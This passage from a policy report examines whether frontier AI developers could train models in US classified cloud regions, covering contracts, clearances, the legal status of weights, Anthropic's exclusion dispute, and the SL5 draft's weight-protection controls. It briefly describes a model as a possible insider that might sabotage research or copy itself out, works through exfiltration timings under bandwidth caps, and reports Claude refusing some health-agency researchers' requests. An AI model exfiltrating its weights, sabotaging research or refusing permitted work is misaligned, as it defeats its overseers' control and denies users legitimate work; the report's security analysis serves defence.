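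A managed training service, in which the cloud company also maintains the operating system, would shift more duties from the developer to the company. The drawback is that more of the company's software would then run beneath the developer's model.

DISA wrote its default terms for government data, and some of them would be a problem for a private developer. The department should have exclusive control of the encryption keys. It owns whatever its users place or create in the cloud, unless the contract provides otherwise. The cloud company must be able to isolate one customer's data so that authorized government investigators can examine it without the company's involvement. A developer that planned to sell the model after training would need the contract to settle who owns the weights and who holds the keys to them, and would want limits on when the government could examine its data.

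### Listed controls and named attackers

DISA assigns an impact level according to the information, and assessors then check that the controls listed for that level are in place. IL6 certifies only that these controls are in place, so a foreign intelligence service might still get into an IL6 region.

DISA describes the harm from disclosure at IL4, IL5 and IL6 in the same words, as a "serious adverse effect". Higher levels cover more closely held information and have stricter handling rules, but DISA does not state that they assume a stronger attacker. In its severity codes for vulnerabilities, a flaw belongs in the worst category if exploiting it would directly and immediately cause a loss, and the definition also leaves out how much skill the exploit would take. The SL5 draft, by contrast, starts with a description of the attacker.

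In both guides, DISA disclaims any warranty that following its settings "will make a system 100 percent secure". The disclaimer is partly legal boilerplate, but attackers have broken into accredited government systems before.

The accreditation is still valuable. The officials who choose the controls know which states attack American systems, and a closed network run by cleared staff removes many of the usual ways in. An assessor can also check whether the listed controls are in place, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a foreign intelligence service would fail to break in after several years of trying.

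Parts of the process do look at attacks directly. When the NSA evaluates a key-management system, its analysts study how design flaws could let an attacker reach the data or the keys. They prefer to test the system themselves but will accept the cloud company's own statement where testing isn't feasible. The company requests the evaluation, which covers the keys but not the rest of the region.

A developer deciding whether to move its weights into a region would want to estimate the chance that a given state could steal them despite the controls. The best public evidence is the list of controls, but the authorization file is more useful because it records the risks that officials knowingly accepted. These risks can differ between clouds with the same label, and DISA warns its assessors that a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the defence department should not. DISA provides the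 files for defence-only clouds through its catalogue, so a developer would probably need its sponsor's help to read one before moving in.

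## The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract and what it can buy

A provisional authorization shows that a cloud may hold classified work, but a defence office still needs a contract to buy services from it. The department's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). An AI developer that wanted to use a classified region through existing government channels would probably need to go through JWCC or its successor. The contract's terms therefore affect whether developers could lawfully use these regions and whether anyone would build them large enough for frontier training.

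### Terms of the contract

Demarest (2022) reported the four awards on 7 December 2022 in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*. JEDI was an earlier plan to buy the department's cloud from a single company. JWCC is an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, under which the government settles the terms with several suppliers in advance and then buys through separate task orders. The four companies share one ceiling of $9 billion, so an order with Amazon leaves less for the other three.

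The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021) provides for decentralized ordering, in which offices across the Defense Department can place orders through their own contracting officers. An office typically brings its needs to DISA, which helps it estimate costs and prepare the documents, and the cloud companies then compete for the order. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a report from a military communications conference, put the average time to award at 45 business days.

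Larger customers also pool their demand. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced one task order for each of the four companies, so that Navy and Marine Corps users could choose among them and the department could get the discounts that providers give on bigger contracts.

The companies had to offer unclassified services as soon as they won, Secret services within 60 days and Top Secret services within 180 days. These deadlines covered delivery of the services and the paperwork for authorizing them, but DISA had no deadline for approving them. That may explain why, more than two years after the award, Google's IL6 entry in the 2025 copy of DISA's list still allowed only testing.

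The JWCC contract has a three-year base period and two one-year options. The second option would run from 28 November 2026 to 27 November 2027, and exercising it is entirely the government's decision. Reports differ on the contract's length. MeriTalk's *DISA's Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access* calls it a ten-year contract, while Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* gives an estimated completion date of June 2028. Forrester's date is close to five years from the December award plus the six-month extension that federal service contracts often allow. A later modification could have lengthened the term, but the department's plan to award a successor in 2027 fits five years much better than ten.

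### Orders so far

Perez, a reporter for the government technology outlet MeriTalk, put total orders at more than $3.9 billion "as of the last fiscal year", which probably means September 2025. By June 2026 the total had almost doubled. Jeff Marshall, who directs hosting and computing at DISA, told MeriTalk that the department had placed 205 task orders with a life-cycle value of just over $7.2 billion, an average of about $35 million each.

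AFCEA's report from the same month quotes DISA's JWCC programme manager, Alee Long, as saying that more than 200 orders had a life-cycle value of "just over $7 million". That would be about $35,000 an order, so she almost certainly said or meant "billion".

The department has committed much less money than the life-cycle figure suggests. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reported in September that the department had obligated, or legally committed to spend, about $1 billion, based on data from GovTribe, which tracks government contracts. The life-cycle figure probably also counts later years that nobody has funded yet, and public data may miss some classified orders. Amazon had received 55 percent of the obligated money, Microsoft 28 percent, and Oracle and Google together 17 percent.

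Long also said that most JWCC work is at IL5 and IL6. She didn't say how much is at each level, and IL5 is unclassified, so the share that runs in classified regions is unclear.

### From JWCC Next to the Unified Cloud Marketplace

DISA originally planned a direct replacement called JWCC Next. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation* reported that the request for bids would come in the first quarter of 2026. In May a government notice renamed the project the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM) and widened it to all cloud services that hold a provisional authorization (reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us, *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)*, 2026).

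The marketplace will have three tiers under two contracts. UCM Core, the first tier, is for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest public clouds. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reported a solicitation notice dated 8 September 2026, with bids due on 6 October.

| | JWCC | UCM Core |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | US-based hyperscalers, chosen by open competition |
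| Customers | The defence department, and some partners in its work | Customers across the federal government |
| Ceiling | $9 billion | $21.6 billion |
| Term | Three years, plus two options of one year | Five years, plus one option of five years |
| Position in October 2026 | In its fourth year | Bids due 6 October; award projected for July to September 2027 |

If DISA makes the Core award at the end of September 2027, JWCC will have only about two months left. The request for bids already came out roughly half a year late, so an extension of JWCC is quite possible.

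The other contract, UCM Premier, covers the remaining tiers. Tier two is for software companies, platform companies and smaller infrastructure clouds that already hold a provisional authorization. Tier three is for newer firms, which could join while still seeking that authorization. DISA expects to issue the final solicitation in early 2027 and make awards in the third quarter.

Premier could matter to AI developers because most firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are not hyperscalers. Tier three would also loosen the circular rule linking authorizations and contracts, though a company seeking IL6 authorization would still need a cleared building.

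### Who may order, and for whom

The work statement in the Defense Information Systems Agency's release opens JWCC to the whole defence department. It also allows other "foreign and domestic mission partners" to use the contract, but only when their use is tied to the department's own business and military operations. A billing form in the same release lists "DOJ", presumably the Justice Department, as an example customer, so the defence department seems to have expected some orders from other federal departments. UCM Core would extend such ordering to federal departments in general.

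A private developer could not place an order for itself under either contract. It could take part as a supplier, because each cloud company runs a marketplace for other firms' products. Under JWCC, the cloud company may not add a charge to those products without an approved exception. Being a supplier gets a developer's finished model into a classified region but does not give the developer computing capacity for training.

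A defence office could also hire a developer to train a model and pay for the computing through JWCC, if the developer and its staff could get the necessary clearances and sponsorship. That would work for a model the department wanted for itself. It would be harder to justify if the developer also meant to sell the model to the public, because the office would be spending defence money on a commercial product and would have to show that the run served the department's operations. Several rival developers would each need such a sponsor, and an office has little reason to pay for four similar training runs when it needs one model.

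UCM Core would widen the choice of sponsors. The Energy Department, for example, already works with private companies through its national laboratories, and IFP's proposal for secure AI sites follows that model. But an Energy Department order would still be a government purchase for a government purpose. Developers would need a different contract to spend their own money in a classified region.

### Renting capacity and building it

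JWCC customers order services from a catalogue, and the cloud company provides them from what it has installed. The December 2022 award came with no funds and no obligation to place orders, as Forrester noted, so none of the four companies could count on revenue from it when deciding how much to build.

The contract requires a company to run at least two data centres in the United States for each service level from the start of that level. Within 18 months of the award, the company needed three, with at least two of them 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. The clause covers the number of sites and whether one can take over from another, but it sets no minimum for power or chips, so a company could comply with three quite small buildings. A company could also comply by putting a large cluster in one of the three, but the other two would do little for a training run.

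The contract also provides for reserved resources, which customers pay for over a set period at a different price from on-demand use. A large enough reservation could persuade a provider to build a new cluster. But Amazon's first classified region took eighteen months from award to opening, and Microsoft took as long to bring GPT-4 to the intelligence agencies. If a cluster ordered now took the same time, it would open in the spring of 2028, after JWCC's last option had expired. The defence office ordering it would need permission for the order to run past the end of the contract, or would have to wait for UCM Core, whose first award is still most of a year away.

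### The ceiling and the price of one site

IFP estimated that a full-scale SL5 facility would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even at $20 billion, the low end of that range, a provider recovering the cost over five years would have to charge $4 billion a year, before power and staff. JWCC's ceiling averages $1.8 billion a year over its five years, and UCM Core's averages $2.16 billion over ten. Even if the department spent either contract's entire ceiling on such a site, it would cover only about half of that annual charge.

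Much less is left to spend under JWCC than the contract's ceiling. If DISA counts orders against the ceiling at their life-cycle value, about $1.8 billion remains, and other users will want most of it.

This comparison has limits, because officials can raise a ceiling or write a separate contract for one large cluster. A ceiling also limits only what the government buys through that contract. Amazon's announced expansion of its government regions, at up to $50 billion, is larger than the JWCC and UCM Core ceilings combined. Amazon presumably expects to recover the money from many contracts, including those of the intelligence agencies. The low ceilings are therefore better evidence of what the defence department plans to buy than of what cloud companies can build.

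### Terms that developers could reuse

Some of JWCC's terms would be useful in a contract for developers. All four companies follow the same cybersecurity plan, so a customer can compare them on price and service without checking whether one has weaker security. A similar plan for developers' hosts would prevent a developer from moving faster than its rivals by choosing the least secure host.

Having several suppliers also lets the customer switch between them. If a task order requires it, the cloud company must write a portability plan that explains how to extract all of the customer's data and settings and how the company will erase what remains. A developer would want both extraction and erasure covered for its model weights. Under JWCC, however, the government decides where the data goes. Moving a training run is also harder than moving files, because code tuned for one company's chips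 may need a lot of work before it runs well on another's.

Each company must provide a calculator at every classification level that shows customers its contract prices in advance, including those for reserved capacity. It must price new services consistently with its commercial catalogue, but the contract also has a schedule of premiums and fees, so classified services may still cost more. A purpose-built cluster wouldn't be in the catalogue, so the customer would have to negotiate its price.

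For AI, the most valuable of these terms may be "commercial parity". The companies had to make their classified services match their commercial ones within 18 months of the award, and they must replace hardware to keep pace. They must also submit each new commercial service for authorization at every level within 30 days of its release. The gap in available models between GovCloud and the classified regions suggests that parity is some way off. A developer would need a firmer guarantee of parity, because the same training run costs more and takes longer on a cluster that is one generation of chips behind.

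JWCC also gives the department information that the companies keep from the public. Each company must report monthly how many physical processor cores, including those of graphics chips, are in use and how many are free, in total and for each availability zone. DISA should therefore already know how much spare computing capacity the classified regions have. Officials considering the proposal could sensibly start with those reports, and developers sharing a site could ask their host for the same figures.

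The terms on control would need the most rewriting to suit rival AI developers. The department can set security policy for everything that runs under JWCC, monitor its use and turn individual services on or off. This is reasonable when every customer belongs to the department or works for it. Rival developers would have to agree on who held those powers, because whoever could turn off a service could stop a competitor's training run.

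## Which companies and people may use a classified region

To use a classified region, an AI developer would need more than a willing government buyer and a suitable contract. The company and its staff would also have to meet separate rules on who may handle classified work. Congress and the executive branch wrote these rules for defence contractors, on the assumption that the secrets belong to the government.

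### Clearing a company

Private companies hold classified information under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the defence department and many civilian agencies.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance without a sponsor, which must be a government office or a contractor that already has clearance. The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of government work. DCSA then decides whether to grant the clearance, which covers the company as well as its building. The Department of Commerce awards classified contracts only to companies with an active clearance. It also forbids classified work until officials have issued form DD 254, which sets out the contract's security requirements. On a subcontract, the prime contractor prepares the form. A developer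 could therefore gain access as a subcontractor to a cleared firm such as Palantir, or by contracting directly with the government.

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning that a foreign party has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information, even if it has never used that power. Companies must declare foreign shareholdings of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts, and foreign sales that make up 30 percent or more of revenue. A frontier developer with customers worldwide and overseas investors would probably have to declare several of these.

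Declaring foreign interests doesn't disqualify a company. If a foreign minority shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign owner has effective control, DCSA can require a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares. Negotiating these terms takes time, and a developer that raises money from foreign funds every year might have to renegotiate them repeatedly.

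DCSA gave Anthropic, a frontier developer, a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One case doesn't establish a typical time, but a developer that waited that long to start a training run would fall well behind its rivals.

Getting a sponsor is harder than waiting for a clearance. Anthropic had government customers who wanted its models for classified work, but a company that wanted a clearance only to protect its own commercial product would have no government need for a sponsor to certify. DCSA also ends clearances that companies no longer need.

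### Clearing the researchers

Each employee who handles classified information also needs a personal clearance, and a cleared employer must apply for it. Investigators examine the person's finances, criminal record, foreign relatives and other foreign ties. A Secret clearance usually takes several months and a Top Secret clearance often takes most of a year, although some applicants get interim access sooner. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information needed for the job.

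Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, so permanent residents do not qualify. The one exception is a limited access authorization, which DCSA can give to a non-citizen with rare skills that a particular government contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government is willing to release to the person's own country, so Chinese citizens are very unlikely to get one.

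Frontier laboratories recruit from all over the world, and many of their researchers came to the United States as graduate students. The laboratories do not publish their staff's citizenship, so only a hypothetical example can show how many people they might lose. Suppose a training team has 100 people, 40 of whom are not citizens, and one in ten of the citizens fails or declines the background investigation. Fifty-four people could then work inside the region, many of them only after months of waiting. The loss could be worse if the 46 left outside included the few people who understood a critical part of the training software.

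A developer could have uncleared researchers write and test code on smaller models outside the region, and have cleared colleagues run it inside, where the weights are. Government software teams already do something similar when they build on unclassified systems and install on classified ones. Dividing the work this way would work best for routine code. When a run failed in an unfamiliar way, the researcher best able to diagnose it might not be allowed to see the logs.

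The security benefit of the citizenship rule is debatable. The rule excludes people whom a foreign government can pressure through their legal status or a future return home. But foreign intelligence services have also recruited US citizens with clearances, and a developer could vet non-citizens closely without excluding them all.

### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

Until 2026, a contractor that wanted to run its own classified computing generally had to build the system on its own premises. On 30 June, AWS announced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets cleared companies use the Secret cloud instead. Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, credited years of joint work with DISA and DCSA for the service, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. The service is the nearest existing precedent for a private developer renting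 space in a classified region.

The service has a provisional authorization at IL6 and launched only in the Secret-East region. Each customer gets its own tenancy in the same region the defence department uses, according to MeriTalk. AWS manages the machines, and customers pay for what they use. Northrop Grumman, the aircraft and weapons manufacturer, was the first to run classified work there. Research centres and universities under DCSA's oversight are also eligible.

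A company still has to do most of what it would have done for a system of its own:

1. Join the NISP, with the sponsor and facility clearance that this requires.
2. Get DCSA's approval for the system it plans to run.
3. Connect from a secure facility that it already has, or arrange to use one.
4. Install a private, dedicated line from that facility to the region.

A company also needs a contract that calls for the work. In 2024 DCSA sent cleared companies a letter on using the cloud (summarised in Executive Gov, 2024). Under the letter, a DCSA official can authorize IL6 use after verifying the contract requirement. A contractor that decides midway through a job to move to the cloud should first ask the contracting officer.

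The phrase "contractor-owned classified workloads" can mislead, because the contractor owns the system but the government owns the information that makes the work classified. Northrop Grumman might use the service to design an aircraft for the Air Force, but if an AI developer asked to train a chatbot there for public sale, DCSA would have no classified contract to check the request against.

Amazon says that customers can set up new environments in days, rather than the months needed to buy hardware and fit out a building. Newcomers would still have to wait for facility and staff clearances, and Northrop Grumman already had both, so its experience is weak evidence of how they would fare. AWS is also offering customers up to $20 million in credits over three years to help them move. That is useful for engineering software but far less than the cost of a frontier training run, and the service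 has no announced customer that trains models on that scale.

For Top Secret work, the nearest equivalent is using Westway's rooms, which AWS says cuts the time to get started by more than 70 percent. This option is meant for firms building products for government customers, so it is restricted to the same purpose.

### Weights that are not government secrets

A developer with a clearance and a sponsor would still have to settle the legal status of its model. Officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes a model that a company trains with its own money, data and staff. The executive order on classification also requires that the information fall within a listed subject, such as technology relating to national security, and that its disclosure be likely to cause damage. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition.

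There are four plausible ways around this, and they differ most in what they would do to the developer's business.

An agency could hire the developer under a classified contract to train the model for government use. The agency could then classify the weights, because the developer had produced them for the government. The contract could instead keep the weights unclassified, even though the machines are approved for Secret. The developer would then need permission to take the weights out, because reviewers treat anything leaving a classified system as classified until they clear it.

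Reviewers can check a document or a short program for classified information by reading it, but they can't check several terabytes of model weights that way. They would have to rely on the history of the training run to confirm that only unclassified data went into it. That should be possible on separate hardware that holds no government data. It would be harder in a shared IL6 region, where only software may separate the run from Secret work.

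To classify a commercial model's weights, officials would first need some form of ownership or control over them. They might argue that a regulator with the power to block a release already has control, but this would be a novel reading of the classification order, and the developer would surely challenge it. If the officials succeeded, everyone with access to the weights would need a clearance. The developer would have to remove non-citizens from the project and take the model off ordinary commercial clouds. It could not sell the model to the public unless the government declassified the weights or approved a way to serve answers from a classified system. For a company that depends on subscriptions, this would come close to nationalising the product.

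Congress could pass a new statute to protect model weights, as it has for other privately generated information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons data is Restricted Data even if a private scientist works it out independently. The act also has a milder category, Safeguards Information, which covers unclassified details of security at nuclear plants. Plant operators must lock up this information and vet the people who see it, and disclosing it can be a crime, but nobody needs a security clearance. A similar law for model weights could require developers to protect the weights and give developers access to government vetting, while leaving the decision to sell with the company. A law modelled on Restricted Data would be much stricter, since it could make a model secret as soon as training ended.

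**The same protection without classification.** A developer that copied the standards of a classified region in its own data centre could employ non-citizens and release the model when it liked. The SL5 draft takes this approach and replaces clearances with a private vetting scheme. Anyone who stole the weights would still face prosecution under trade-secret law, which punishes theft for a foreign government more heavily.

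| Route | Who could work on the weights | Commercial release |
|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Cleared citizens, with rare exceptions at Secret | Only with the government's approval |
| Classified weights | The same, wherever the weights were kept | Blocked until the government declassified them or approved another arrangement |
| New statute | Whoever Congress allowed | Anything from free release to a ban |
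| Unclassified enclave | Whoever passed the company's vetting | The developer's decision |

The unclassified enclave fits commercial training best, but it makes the least use of existing classified regions, since the developer would copy their design without becoming a tenant. If the government wanted to offer its own sites to commercial developers, a narrow statute would probably be the cleanest way.

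### Supplying models in 2026

A company can sell a finished model for classified use without any of these routes. Edwards reported that the eight companies that signed the May 2026 agreements for IL6 and IL7 networks were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also provide the clouds that run the models. Nvidia is supplying its Nemotron models, whose weights are open, so the department can inspect and modify them. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot. The department wanted several suppliers so that it could switch between them. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later called the department's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

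The agreements cover using models, so they do not show that the department would let any of the eight train there for its own purposes.

### Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic was not on the list, although its models had been among the first on classified networks. It had a Top Secret facility clearance, a model for national security customers (Claude Gov), and a two-year defence agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The dispute that led to its exclusion began in autumn 2025. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

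On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10, which governs purchases for national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

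The government argued that commanders could not depend on a model whose maker claimed a say in how they used it. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations, and described the model as a "black box". He also cited Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press. In court the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. In April MeriTalk quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

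Anthropic replied that it was being punished for its public views on AI safety. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave the California court evidence that it could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down, and the government did not rebut this.

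The courts have split:

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. The department remained free to choose another supplier.
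- **Washington.** On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too.

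The rulings differ partly because the statutes differ and partly because the judges drew different conclusions from the same events. Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one health agency, which the D.C. Circuit counted as evidence that the model might fail the military when needed. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court also found the designation was a response to the failed contract talks and was not caused by Anthropic's speech.

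On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that the department had announced its conclusion before doing the required review. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That forecast is uncertain because courts grant few such requests.

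For now, the panel's ruling leaves the department free to exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's injunction protects the company's business elsewhere. The department did not wait for the courts, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work on Claude to other models, Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other parts of the government still wanted the technology. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, had become available in the unclassified GovCloud to public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks.

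Anthropic lost customers but could keep training models because it trained them on commercial infrastructure. A developer training inside a defence-sponsored region could also have lost access to the infrastructure it trained on. The designation could have done this without revoking the developer's clearance, because both laws work through procurement, and ending the contract would have removed the basis for the tenancy. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, the way a company trains its model can be enough to make it a risk, even if the company has done nothing hostile.

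Hegseth's original ban went further. Amazon is a defence contractor and also hosts Claude on its public cloud, so the ban, read literally, would have forced it to choose between the two. Lin found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no such power. She had blocked the measures provisionally before then, but her final ruling came nearly six months after the announcement, and a long interruption could ruin a training run's schedule.

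A developer considering a government-sponsored site would therefore want protection in its contract, most importantly a long notice period, a right to finish a training run already under way, and a guaranteed way to remove its weights if the government ended the arrangement. An agency could agree to those terms, but it could not promise that a later president or Congress would keep them in place.

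## What the accreditation lacks for protecting model weights

A developer that found a sponsor, cleared its staff and negotiated a safe exit would protect its weights with the controls that IL6 and ICD 705 require. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard that builds on both sets of rules and adds what they think AI models need. Comparing the standard with those rules is the most direct way to see what a classified region lacks.

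### The SL5 draft and its attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, produced the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force aims to let US laboratories switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of choosing to. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed doesn't imply that they endorse everything in it.

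The attacker here is the one RAND's scale defines for SL5, with about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that a state backs these experts with infrastructure and access it has built up over decades. Such an attacker might have an agent or hidden access at a supplier before the developer has chosen a site.

The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. It argues that at that point the company earns more by using a model internally than by serving it to customers, so the design keeps the model off the internet. The developer decides which models need this protection. The draft also covers research code, training data and the model's outputs, and it treats the model itself as a possible insider that might try to sabotage research or copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no separate measures for that threat,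 because most of the defences against spies would also help with it.

The additions are an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that also underlies IL6. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The full control-by-control comparison with IL6 is due in later versions, so nobody can yet use the draft to count the controls an IL6 region lacks. Thiergart and colleagues also think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705. NIST (2026) listed a talk on an overlay of that kind, called AI705, in the programme of its July workshop on AI data centre security.

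### Weight enclaves and signed code

Thiergart and colleagues keep the air gap around the whole site and add a second boundary inside it, around the machines that handle the weights directly. They call this inner area a weight enclave. The developer trains, runs and fine-tunes the model there, and researchers who study the model's internal workings run their tools there too. Workstations, most experiments and less sensitive models stay on the wider air-gapped network, so an intruder who took over a researcher's workstation would still have to get into the enclave to reach the weights.

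Each enclave must fit inside one building, and a developer with several enclaves may not link them directly by network. Enclaves need physical separation as well as software barriers, but the draft doesn't specify whether that means separate racks, rooms or buildings. Any of these would exceed what IL6 guarantees a tenant, because DISA accepts software separation between Secret missions. A tenant that designs its own virtual network still depends on the host to set aside the hardware.

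A program may run inside the enclave only if someone has tested, approved and digitally signed it. The signature stops matching if anyone alters the file. Researchers may not code interactively there, typing a command and seeing the result at once, because every command would be untested code running beside the weights. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run in confined machines on the wider network, where code can skip the full human review.

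SP 800-53 already has a control that allows only approved software to run. The draft requires it to cover everything with direct access to the weights, down to the small programs that run on the accelerators (the chips that do the training). This would block most code that an intruder brought in, but not a malicious change to an open-source package if the testers missed it and signed the package.

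### A cap on outgoing data

SP 800-53 also tells organisations to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, but it leaves the method to them. Thiergart and colleagues use a method that relies on the weights being large. They put a hardware limiter on the enclave's outgoing connection, so that no more than a fixed number of bits can leave each second. Malicious software inside the enclave can't raise the limit, which holds even if nobody notices the theft.

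A thief needs 8S/B seconds to copy out the weights, where S is their size in bytes and B is the bandwidth cap in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |

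These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection without interruption. If the thief used only a tenth of it to avoid detection, each transfer would take ten times as long. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter first would halve the times but degrade the model somewhat.

The draft sets no threshold and tells developers to choose a rate that suits the model and the attacker. That choice is harder than the table suggests, because the SL5 attacker is willing to work for years and could easily wait 93 days. A cap of 1 Mbit/s is useful mainly because it gives the defenders three months to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data. Without detection, the cap would have to be low enough for the model to lose most of its value before the attacker had copied all the weights.

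The cap fails if the legitimate output is as large as the weights. Suppose 100,000 copies of a model work as automated researchers, and each sends 50 tokens (text fragments of about four characters) a second out of the enclave. Together they send 20 megabytes a second, or 160 Mbit/s, so the developer has to set the cap at least that high. A thief with the same bandwidth could remove 1 TB in about 14 hours. This is a problem for the draft because automated research is its main use case.

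Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest ways to shrink the output. The developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If that reasoning made up nine tenths of the text in the example, the necessary rate would fall to 16 Mbit/s and the theft would take almost six days. The model could also send out short experiment plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. Where these measures aren't enough, they say the developer needs other controls but don't specify which.

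An attacker could copy a model with 30 billion parameters through a 10 Mbit/s cap in under seven hours, and a 10-megabyte description of a training method in eight seconds. The cap therefore protects only large models, and the know-how behind them needs other defences.

Large transfers that the developer wants, such as moving a model to another site, must go on encrypted drives, so guards must control the doors as strictly as the limiter controls the cable. Training one model across several sites also becomes much harder. The general idea of limiting transfer rates has some support outside the Task Force. Guo and Tomlinson, in NIST's draft on AI data centres, mention rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways as an option for some high-security sites.

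### Accelerators that shut out their host computer

In an ordinary AI server, a host computer loads programs onto the accelerators and moves data in and out of them. A hacker or administrator who controls the host can often read the data on the accelerators. A classified region reduces this risk by using cleared administrators, but the developer still has to trust every one of them and all the software on the host.

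Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip closes a region of its memory to the host before decrypting them there. It encrypts the results before reopening the region to the host. The chip controls these settings, so even someone with full control of the host can't change them. Each chip also uses a factory-installed identity key to sign a report on the software it started with. Another machine can check this report, a step called attestation, before sending the chip any weights.

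A training run spreads the model over thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A tap on a cable between two of them would be inside the region's perimeter defences, so the draft requires encryption on these links too. It also requires tamper protection on the chips, because data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it.

Current chips don't do all of this. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected part of the host's own processor, and commercial designs don't try to defend against physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the host's processor from the parts the owner has to trust. This shows the idea is feasible, but the design is a long way from being sold in hundreds of thousands of chips.

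Even if every program carries a valid signature, a compromised host could run several individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. The chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) could enforce an approved sequence, or engineers could merge the operations into larger programs and check each merged program as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method would work for real training.

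Chip makers have to build hardware security features into a design before it goes to the factory, so developers must ask for them years ahead. DISA and the intelligence agencies can't supply them by accrediting a building. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the IFP proposal for secure AI sites, Nevo suggests that the government pay to transfer anti-tamper and emission-control technology to commercial chip designers. Nevo notes that the government has sometimes withheld such technology because it was sensitive.

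### Staff, incoming data and connections between sites

**Two-person rules.** Operations on the weights, or on the keys that protect them, need approval from two people, including one from the small group with the highest level of vetting. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The same rule applies to rooms, where two authorised people must be present at all times and everyone else needs an escort.

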